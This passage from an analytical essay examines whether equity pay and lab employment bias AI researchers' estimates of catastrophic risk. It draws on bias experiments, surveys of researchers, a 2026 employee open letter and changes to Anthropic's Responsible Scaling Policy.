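In the English experiment, some people traded real shares with real money, some traded with pretend money, and some invested in assets tied to the results of American baseball teams. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, in which Margalit and Shayo summarise their results, reports that the shift was largest among those who put real money into real companies, equal to 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They could not detect a shift among people using pretend money. Those with real shares also became 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market,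 from about 24%. Their investment returns made little difference.

Whether the money is real seems to matter more than the amount, at least between $50 and $100, perhaps because people pay more attention to real money. This would mean that even a small shareholding could change a lab researcher's outlook. She might start following the share price, read what investors write about her employer, and think more about what a delayed model would cost the company. Those costs are real, and she might have given them too little weight before.

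### How far this carries over to a lab

The stakes in all these experiments were tiny compared with a lab researcher's. The smaller Israeli portfolio was worth less than a day's average wage. A grant of $400,000 in shares is 8,000 times as large as that portfolio, and the researcher would hold parts of it for years rather than weeks. An effect too small to detect at $100 could be considerable at $400,000. Jha and Shayo say that larger holdings might well work as direct incentives.

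None of the studies asked anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They dealt with a judge's award, the value of a company, the effects of drugs, and votes. Answers about the first two could be checked within the hour, unlike an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

A safety researcher has far more reason to want the truth than someone who stands to win $1 for a good guess, because if AI kills everyone, it kills her too. But this protects her judgement less than it seems to, because one employee's beliefs have very little effect on whether the catastrophe happens and a large effect on her own peace of mind. She can therefore believe something comforting at almost no extra danger to herself, much as a voter can hold a careless opinion because one vote rarely decides an election. The people with the strongest personal reason to be accurate are the few whose decision would stop a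 release, and they tend to hold the most shares.

Together, the experiments suggest that working for one side biases people even when they are paid a flat fee, and that owning shares changes people's views even when the sums are trivial. They don't show that the bias grows with the stake. That could be because it doesn't, or because no one has tested sums anywhere near those at an AI lab.

### Paying evaluators in cash

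Some people in AI safety propose that labs use only cash to pay staff who evaluate risk, so that their pay doesn't depend on the company's success. They are not asking labs to pay these staff less.

One objection to the proposal is that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash. A critic guessed that mid-level researchers at the big labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. But the proposal covers only evaluators. For a team of 50, the cost would be about $30 million a year, which a large lab could raise by selling the same shares to investors.

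Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. A lab would have to specify who assesses a model's risks, who decides on its release, and how much weight other employees' opinions get. Labs probably ought to do that anyway. But if an evaluator paid in cash writes a report for an executive with $50 million in shares, the person making the decision is as conflicted as before. The rule would also make it awkward to move between teams, since a researcher who joined the evaluators would lose any future growth in her equity. Good researchers might refuse to join them at a company they expected to prosper.

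Others argue that equity gives staff a reason to care about the long run, because an accident would make their shares worthless. This is true, but the losses are lopsided. Imagine that a release has a 95% chance of raising the share price by a fifth and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company. Someone with $1 million in shares can expect to gain

> 0.95 × $200,000 − 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $140,000

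An employee who holds $1 million in company shares and expects to gain from a release would want it to go ahead, even if a disaster would cost the public $100 billion. One commenter on the proposal recalled that American banking law used to make investors liable for more than they had invested when a bank failed. If a disaster cost the employee another $1 million besides her shares, her expected gain would still be $90,000. Liability would have to be much larger to change what she wanted, and few employees could pay it.

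The evidence that paying people in cash reduces bias is limited. The agents paid a flat $9 were about as biased as those whose pay depended on the result. Carlsmith noted that people can also fear losing a salary, for instance if cancelling a model could lead to job cuts.

Even so, the change would cost little for a small team, and it would remove a motive that outsiders can't measure. It should come with some protection against dismissal, because otherwise it would remove only the more visible half of the problem.

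### Selling shares, and giving them away

An evaluator who already has equity can sell the part that has vested. But if the company is publicly listed and she sells a week after seeing alarming test results that the public doesn't know about, she may be breaking insider trading law. She could avoid this by agreeing in advance to sell every batch on the day it vests.

A researcher who sells her shares loses the incentive but may keep the opinions she formed while holding them. The Israeli voters who lost their assets before the election had shifted as much as anyone. It would be better never to have held the shares. Anthropic applies a similar rule to the trustees who elect a majority of its board. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly.

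According to the same report, Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. For a founder with a hypothetical $10 billion in shares, a 10% rise in the price would be worth $1 billion. Under the pledge, she would keep $200 million of that and give $800 million to causes she supports. If bias depended only on personal gain, the pledge would cut it by four fifths.

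There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, she can already buy nearly everything a person could want with the first $2 billion, so another $200 million may hardly tempt her, with or without the pledge. Second, the other $800 million still gives her a reason to want a higher price, as with Thomas's pledge. The agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they didn't share the profits, and someone who has chosen a cause is likely to feel more strongly about it than they did about a stranger's company.

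Someone who hopes for a higher share price so that she can save lives with the money also has less reason to be embarrassed than someone who wants to buy a yacht, so she may never check her own reasoning for bias. A pledge to give the money away is admirable for other reasons, and it should reassure anyone who thinks the founders just want to be rich, but it is a poor guarantee of their judgement about risk.

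Giving the shares away early would do more, as long as the charity sold them at once, because the cause would then have its money whatever happened to the company. It would not reduce the founders' power, since they can donate the equity and still control the vote, according to Fortune.

The English experiment could test whether money pledged to charity still biases people. A third of the participants would keep any profit from their shares, a third would give it to a charity they had picked, and a third would get no shares. If the charity group's views shifted as much as those of the group that kept the profit, pledges would offer little protection against bias.

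### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A lab's safety report could list how much equity each author holds, so that readers can judge how much it might have affected the authors' judgement. This is the standard response to conflicts of interest in medicine and finance.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict generally didn't discount the advice enough. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict can also give more biased advice than those who haven't. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines two reasons for this. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for the discount she expects, and she may also feel entitled to exaggerate because her listener has been warned.

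To see how this can backfire, take an adviser who knows that something is worth $100 and profits if her client overvalues it. Without disclosure she says $120 and the client believes her. With disclosure, she says $140 and the client takes off $10 to be safe. He ends up at $130, further from the truth than if he had never known. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, say that some researchers have found benefits from disclosure, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. A safety researcher who has persuaded herself that a model is safe isn't lying, so readers who look for signs of dishonesty won't find any.

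Competition might discipline advisers better than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had people advise clients about the value of jars of coins, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients. Competition does little to discipline a lab's internal evaluators, who have one client and can't lose it to a rival. It might discipline outside evaluators, but only if the people choosing between them wanted accuracy, and a lab that picks its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one.

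Disclosing a stake can make authors feel freer to exaggerate, but this is probably the smaller danger in AI, because rivals and critics read safety reports and would be glad to expose an exaggeration. The larger danger is that readers adjust too little for the stake. A politician who reads that an author owns $2 million in shares can't tell whether to raise a 5% risk estimate to 6% or 20%. Disclosure would be more useful to researchers, who need to know people's holdings to separate the effect of equity on beliefs from that of evidence.

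### Changing how people reach the judgement

The lawsuit experiments suggest a remedy that doesn't require changing pay. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. About half of them had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before guessing the award.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
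| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the group's earlier research, telling people about self-serving bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Writing the list made participants look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped. The instructions may also have contributed to the effect, because they told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse. This experiment had only 49 pairs, so the true effect could be much smaller, as it was when others repeated the 1995 experiment.

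A lab could ask everyone who recommends releasing a model to first write down the best evidence that it is dangerous. This takes an afternoon and would probably help most with people who don't know they are biased, the group that disclosing financial stakes helps least. An employee who wants the release for the money could write down only weak evidence, so someone with no shares should read what they wrote.

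Labs can also adapt the procedure in which participants read the file before they knew their side. An evaluator already knows who employs her, but she can decide before the tests begin what result would count as too dangerous, and she can grade transcripts from several companies' models with the names removed.

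## What researchers inside and outside the labs say they believe

In large surveys, researchers in industry and at universities sound about equally worried about AI. If working for an AI company made people play down the danger, the industry researchers ought to sound less worried. But these surveys weren't designed to test the effect of lab jobs, and they could easily miss a real one.

### Industry and academia

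*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Grace and colleagues offered participants $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people who worry about AI wouldn't be especially likely to respond. Of the roughly 18,500 people they reached, 2,778 (15%) responded.

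About half of the respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia.

Respondents also imagined that AI could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows the median for each.

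| Long-run effect | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about bad ones. Some other differences were larger. On the extinction question, the median answer was 10% among people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

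The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people failing to control AI, and the median was 10%. That is twice the figure for AI causing extinction in any way, which is inconsistent because a specific cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. People evidently don't have a precise number in mind, so a shift of a point or two after joining a company would be hard to detect.

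Medians can also hide differences between groups. Suppose five academics answer 1, 2, 5, 40 and 60%, and five industry researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 12%. Both medians are 5%, but the averages are 21.6% and 6%. If industry jobs calmed only the people who had been most worried, a comparison of medians would miss it. The real answers were also skewed by high values, with an average of 16% for the first extinction question.

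Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect funding influenced how AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. A slanted question would probably shift both groups' answers in the same direction, so it would distort the 5% figure more than the comparison between employers.

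In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Karanam, who did most of the manual sorting of answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was similar in academia and industry.

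These results are consistent with those of Grace and colleagues. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Because only about 126 people named existential risk, a comparison between sectors could detect only a large difference.

### Who counts as industry

Neither survey is strong evidence about frontier labs, because "industry" includes any company whose staff do AI research, and most of those companies have never trained a frontier model. A researcher who improves product recommendations for an online shop has no particular reason to believe that frontier AI is safe. If lab jobs changed people's views and other industry jobs didn't, the industry average would understate the effect of lab jobs. In a hypothetical case where one industry respondent in ten worked at a lab and lab jobs lowered estimates by 6 points,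 the industry average would fall by only 0.6 points.

Grace and colleagues also invited only people who had recently published. AI academics publish much less after moving to industry, so their survey probably misses many lab employees, especially those doing the most commercially sensitive work.

An older survey, published in 2021 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, has similar limits. They questioned 524 people who had published at two top AI conferences. They noted that researchers influence how AI develops partly through their choice of employer, but a sample of conference authors contains few safety researchers.

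In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed a more relevant group, about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at labs, nonprofits and universities. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. The median answers from the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%, respectively. Both are much higher than 5%, partly because the questions cover more than extinction and partly because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. The respondents were spread over many organisations, so any comparison of employers would have relied on only a few people from each.

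Familiarity with the subject also makes the comparison harder. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. If lab employees hear more about safety at work than a typical professor does, that could raise their estimates of the risk while their equity lowers them, and the two effects might cancel out in the survey. But familiarity may not cause concern, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

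### Interviews with lab staff and academics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about AI that takes over the work of AI researchers and builds its own successors. They separated frontier labs from other companies. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four used to, and nine were academics.

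Twenty of the 25 researchers called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to it. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and they made up most of those who weren't very concerned.

The interviewees had several explanations. A former lab researcher thought that people had been convinced by seeing progress first-hand, as many arguments that AI progress would soon stall turned out to be wrong. Others at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their models will soon be able to do.

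Academics have career incentives too. One PhD student said people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding, while lab leaders encouraged such conversations. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a bad reputation for overpromising.

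Academics aren't a neutral benchmark. Suppose university and lab careers each lower researchers' risk estimates by 3 points. The two groups will agree, and both will be 3 points too low. The effect of a lab job depends on which job the researcher would otherwise have had, so it might be different for someone who would have joined METR than for someone who would have become a professor.

Some of the disagreement seems to have faded since the interviews. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage any time soon. If academics moved towards the insiders' view once they could see the same progress, much of the earlier gap probably arose because the two groups had seen different evidence. But academics could agree with lab staff about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether the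 labs should be building it.

Seven lab researchers is also a very small sample. Field and colleagues didn't choose their 25 participants at random. They invited 182 people, and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. People who spend all day thinking about AI automating research are more likely to agree to talk about it for an hour.

### The letter of July 2026

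In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* with its signatories on 28 July. It had 1,134 of them, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, later gave a total of 1,224.

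Anthropic had just over 5,000 employees by November, so roughly a tenth of its staff signed, or somewhat more if the company was much smaller in July. OpenAI has several thousand employees, and probably less than a tenth of them signed. Fewer than one in 500 employees at Google and Meta signed, but most people at those companies don't work on frontier AI, so that figure is a poor guide to the share of frontier AI staff who signed.

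These shares are also for staff as a whole, so they don't show what safety researchers thought. The signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a network engineer, but also many of the people in charge of safety, such as Saachi Jain at OpenAI, Anca Dragan at Google, Summer Yue at Meta, and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. The share was probably much higher among safety researchers, though calculating it would require a list of everyone on the safety teams.

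Nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign the letter, but they may still be worried. Some may have been on holiday, and others may dislike open letters or think this one too weak. Carlsmith signed this letter but hadn't signed an earlier statement, despite agreeing with part of it.

Signing took little courage, because employees who added their names were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of its co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, apparently because some still saw a risk in signing openly or just wanted privacy.

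The request was mild. It asked governments to work on making a slowdown possible, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta signed although he thought good outcomes were the most likely. Other signers were far more alarmed, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". People with very different risk estimates signed the same text, so a signature doesn't show how much risk the signer sees.

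Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai of Google were among the letter's signatories in July. All three have since quit, so a repeat of the letter by insiders wouldn't include them.

### Insiders who put the risk above 10%

Some lab researchers have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered today's models low-risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

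Both estimates are at least twice the median in the 2023 survey, but Hubinger and Nanda are safety researchers, and most of the people in that survey weren't. 10% isn't especially high compared with the answers Bensinger got from people in their own field. But Bensinger's question was broader and had no ten-year limit, so these figures don't show whether Hubinger and Nanda are more or less worried than similar people outside the labs.

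Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, has said that senior staff are more concerned. Senior staff usually own the most equity, so if owning equity simply made people calmer, they should be the least concerned. But they also tend to have joined early, when most recruits came from the AI safety community, and they see more of the company's internal evidence. Either difference could outweigh an effect of equity. Isolating that effect would require comparing people who joined in the same year and do similar work but own different amounts of equity.

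Alarm has also spread well beyond the labs. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35% of respondents would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, so the rise in support for slowing down may be smaller than it looks. But if support has grown across the field, lab employees who say in 2026 that they favour slowing down may only have changed their views as much as other researchers, and some might have changed them more if they had worked elsewhere.

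### Whether this refutes capture

The evidence from 2026 refutes the simplest version of the capture argument, in which lab employees persuade themselves that AI is safe. Hundreds of them say publicly that it might not be, and some estimate risks that would be unacceptable in other industries.

A more careful version survives. A researcher can think the risk is very high and still come to believe, for bad reasons, that her lab is right to keep building. Let R be her estimate of the chance of catastrophe as things stand, and let R′ be what she thinks the chance would be if her lab stopped training frontier models. If her only concern is preventing a catastrophe, she'll think the lab should carry on when

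> R < R′

Suppose a researcher at a lab puts the chance of catastrophe (R) at 20% and the chance without her lab (R′) at 25%, because she thinks a less careful company would take its place. An outsider who also puts R at 20% might put R′ at 18%, because he thinks the race would slow down with one fewer competitor. They would give the same answer to a survey question about the chance of catastrophe. But R′ is what matters for the lab's conduct, and none of these surveys measured it.

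R′ is also easier to get wrong without noticing. Evidence about AI's capabilities arrives every month and affects R, but nobody can observe what would happen if Anthropic or OpenAI closed. When facts are this scarce, a person's hopes can influence the answer more. R′ is also the number a lab employee would most like to be high, because a high value makes her well-paid job look useful.

Comments on the letter suggest that people vary. David Clyde, who works on making models more capable through pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. He may have concluded that a slowdown has to be negotiated and that his leaving would change nothing. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. He seems to think R is higher than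 it would be if Google stopped, and he still worked there when he wrote the comment. Neither comment shows whether the man's job had changed his mind.

In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described lab leaders and researchers who increasingly felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. They may be right, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. But the belief is also convenient, because it lets people call for a slowdown while continuing to do their jobs.

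*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions academics who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as before. The gap between what people believe and what they do therefore isn't limited to the labs, and lab salaries can't be its only cause.

One could test for bias in R′ by asking employees of several labs whether the world would be safer without their own company, and without each of its rivals. Suppose Anthropic staff say the world would be more dangerous without Anthropic but safer without OpenAI, and OpenAI staff say the opposite. At least one group must be wrong, whatever the truth about AI risk. This wouldn't prove capture, since people probably choose the lab they already think is best. But it would show roughly how much equally well-informed people can disagree when each group has a stake in a different answer.

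### Economics students who gave less from the start

Frey and Meier, who tested whether studying economics makes people selfish, used a method that would work for labs too.

At the University of Zurich, students decided each semester whether to give small sums to two funds that helped other students. Frey and Meier used the records to compare how often each person gave before and after being taught any economics. They found that economics education didn't make people act more selfishly, and that the difference between economics students and others came from who had chosen the subject. If they had compared only advanced students, they would have found that those studying economics gave less, and might have blamed the teaching.

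This is a reason to be careful about attributing lab employees' views to their jobs, but it is not strong evidence that lab jobs have no effect. An economics lecture lasts an hour or two and pays nothing, whereas a lab job takes up most of a person's waking life and may make them rich. Whether students gave a few francs is also weak evidence of what they believed, since a student could have come to think that selfishness is reasonable and kept paying out of habit.

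Frey and Meier also had a fairly clean baseline, because the students made their first decisions before they had learned much economics. A safety researcher may have hoped for years to work at a lab before her first day there. If that hope had already changed her views, a study that started on her first day would count the change as sorting.

### A study that would settle it

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace has led her survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. But the published waves compare different sets of respondents, so they track opinion across the field and can't show how a person's views change after changing jobs. LEAP comes closer to showing this because it surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the spring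 2026 wave, reports that panelists expected a bigger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. LEAP shows that busy experts will keep answering questions, though a general panel is unlikely to include many safety researchers about to join a lab.

A study of lab jobs should start with people who haven't yet chosen an employer, such as new PhD students and fellows on training programmes like MATS. It would survey them every six months for about five years, even if they changed jobs or left the field.

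The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a lab job. People who never applied may differ from those who did, but someone who reached the last round and came second probably wanted the job as much as the person who got it. The estimate is then

> effect of the job = change among those hired − change among those who narrowly missed

The second change can be large. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

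In each round, the researchers should ask participants how likely a catastrophe is, how likely it would be if a named lab stopped training frontier models, and what the lab would have to do before they refused to help. They should also ask participants who are about to start a job how much they expect it to change their answers. Some forecasts that can be checked within a year would help too, because a person whose forecasts become more accurate after joining is probably learning something.

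The main difficulty is numbers. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

> 16 × (s ÷ d)²

people, where d is the effect one hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation of the changes in people's estimates. If individual estimates typically wander by 12 points over the study (a guess), detecting a 4-point effect takes 144 people in each group. Detecting a 2-point effect takes 576. McAleese's count put only 90 technical safety researchers at four big companies in 2025. Even if the true number was three times that, a small effect would be out of reach for years, unless the study also included lab employees who don't work on safety.

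The study would need the labs' help to tell whether capture or good evidence changed new employees' views. The labs could let a random half of the applicants who narrowly missed a job read internal safety results under a confidentiality agreement. If those applicants' views changed as much as the new employees' did, evidence would explain the change. A lab might well refuse to show secret results to people it had just rejected, but it could share the results with government testers instead.

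Equity offers another test, which would cost less to run. When a lab's share price jumps, an employee with many unvested shares has much more to lose than a colleague with few, though both have seen the same evidence about the models. If the first employee's answers become more reassuring over the following months and the second's don't, the money is the most likely reason. This would work even for people already at the labs, as long as they trusted that nobody at their company could see their answers.

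Individual researchers don't have to wait for any of this. If everyone who took a lab job this winter wrote down their answers to the same few questions and sealed them until 2028, there would at least be a baseline that didn't depend on anyone's memory.

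## What people who left say about practice, silence and their own judgement

Before joining, few lab researchers wrote down what they would refuse to do. But since 2023 Anthropic has been publishing its position on what a lab may properly do, and anyone can compare the versions. The biggest change concerns whether a company that fears advanced AI should build the most capable models itself.

### From holding Claude back to leading the field

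Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company released Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also didn't publish most of its capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It still thought it had to train large models, since the most serious safety problems might appear only in them.

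Outsiders have argued for years about how firm this restraint was. Some came away from conversations with Anthropic believing it had promised not to advance the frontier, while some employees say this was only the strategy at the time. Either way, the restraint didn't last. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks. By December 2026, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, was describing Anthropic as a company that keeps releasing the most powerful models in the industry.

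Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until he quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, and then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. He writes that it eventually came to think it should push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so he must have learned about the earliest stage from other people.

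Anthropic's promise to pause is easier to track because the company put it in writing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, traces what happened to this promise.

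| Version | Anthropic's position on pausing |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Same promise, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor is about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to pause, and some of the strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

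Anthropic also changed its policy on AI that automates AI research. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It has since dropped that commitment and set a much higher threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind the best models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

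Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

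Another of the company's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, was that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. The company was in effect admitting that its commercial interests could bias its risk assessments. Removing those consequences makes an honest assessment more likely, but it also means a worrying assessment has less effect on what the company does.

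### Small steps and the Challenger disaster

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation can gradually come to accept what it once thought unacceptable. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers who designed the joints didn't expect hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the ring still had a safety margin, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. When more rings came back damaged, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could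 stop the rings from sealing properly, and managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the people responsible had mostly followed NASA's rules and didn't believe they were gambling with lives.

Comparing each step only with the one before hides how far an organisation has moved. If a company accepts 20% more risk than it did last time, six times in a row, it ends up with about three times the original risk (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), an increase it might have refused to accept all at once.

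Past success can also mislead. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger, but if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, all 24 would still return safely 38% of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). AI companies have released many models without causing a catastrophe, which is similarly weak evidence that the next one is safe, especially since it will be more capable.

David Robinson's account of OpenAI resembles Vaughan's account of NASA. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he led work on its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), summarises the essay he published in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 to explain his resignation. OpenAI's habit was to release a model, find the problems and then patch them. Robinson thinks this helped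 the company grow but won't work once a single failure can be disastrous. He wants labs to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an ordinary human mistake doesn't lead to catastrophe. He and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to think about deeper changes.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). The debating experiments suggested that people who spend years writing safety reports might become too easily reassured. But Robinson left alarmed, so the work doesn't affect everyone that way.

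New recruits may have made gradual change at Anthropic harder to notice. In 2022, the company was withholding its best model from release. By 2025, it sold leading models and had a broad exception to its promise to pause, so people who joined that year had less reason than those who joined in 2022 to be surprised when it dropped the promise in 2026.

### Whether circumstances justified the change

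Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy rightly changed because the world did, and that a company that kept every rule it wrote in 2023 would show stubbornness as much as integrity. In 2023 Anthropic hoped governments would step in before the most difficult safeguards became necessary, and they mostly didn't.

Williams and Freund's reaction supports this defence. They disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. After studying it, they largely agreed with the company's reasons. They also note that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard and had promised regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. They had always doubted that the company would pause. If outsiders can find the reasons convincing, Anthropic's employees could have accepted them without being captured.

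The defence has weaknesses too. Competition was not new in 2026, and Anthropic had warned in its 2023 essay that races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI. The new policy is meant to prevent a situation in which Anthropic pauses, others carry on without strong safeguards, and the world ends up less safe. But in version 3.4 the company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become harmful, and a prediction like that is easier to distort than an account of something that has already happened.

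The argument for leading the field also depends on what a lab does with its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to last less than a month, which would leave very little time for safety work. However, CA23 grants that commercial success has helped Anthropic influence policy and has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

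Vaughan's idea probably fits the move to the frontier better than the end of the promise to pause. Anthropic announced the rewrite that ended the promise, gave its reasons and published a list of revisions, as an organisation does when it knows it is changing its mind. Nobody can point to a similar announcement that pushing the frontier had become acceptable, and people still disagree about whether the company ever ruled it out.

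Anthropic's standards haven't moved only downwards. Zarkesh credits the company with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

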